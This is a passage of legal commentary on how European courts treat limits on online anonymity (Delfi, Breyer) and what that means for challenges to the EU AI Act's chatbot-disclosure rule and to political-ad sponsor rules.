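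The Court left room for limits on commenters' anonymity. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it had allowed Estonia to hold a news site liable for extreme anonymous comments. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it accepted a law requiring phone companies to record the identity of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card, although the applicants raised privacy objections much like those that had succeeded in Korea. European judges might therefore tolerate some identity checks that the Korean court would not, as long as a court weighs the interests before anyone unmasks a speaker.

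So the EU AI Act's chatbot notice is fairly safe from free-speech challenges, but identifying an unknown provider needs care. If HarbourWatch lived in Vienna and a regulator suspected her account of being an unlabelled chatbot, she would have a good argument, based on *Standard*, that a court should weigh her anonymity before the platform handed over her name.

Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply with rules that require sponsors to identify themselves. Google had already done the same in Maryland. Even a lawful disclosure requirement can reduce political speech if large platforms find it easier to leave the market.
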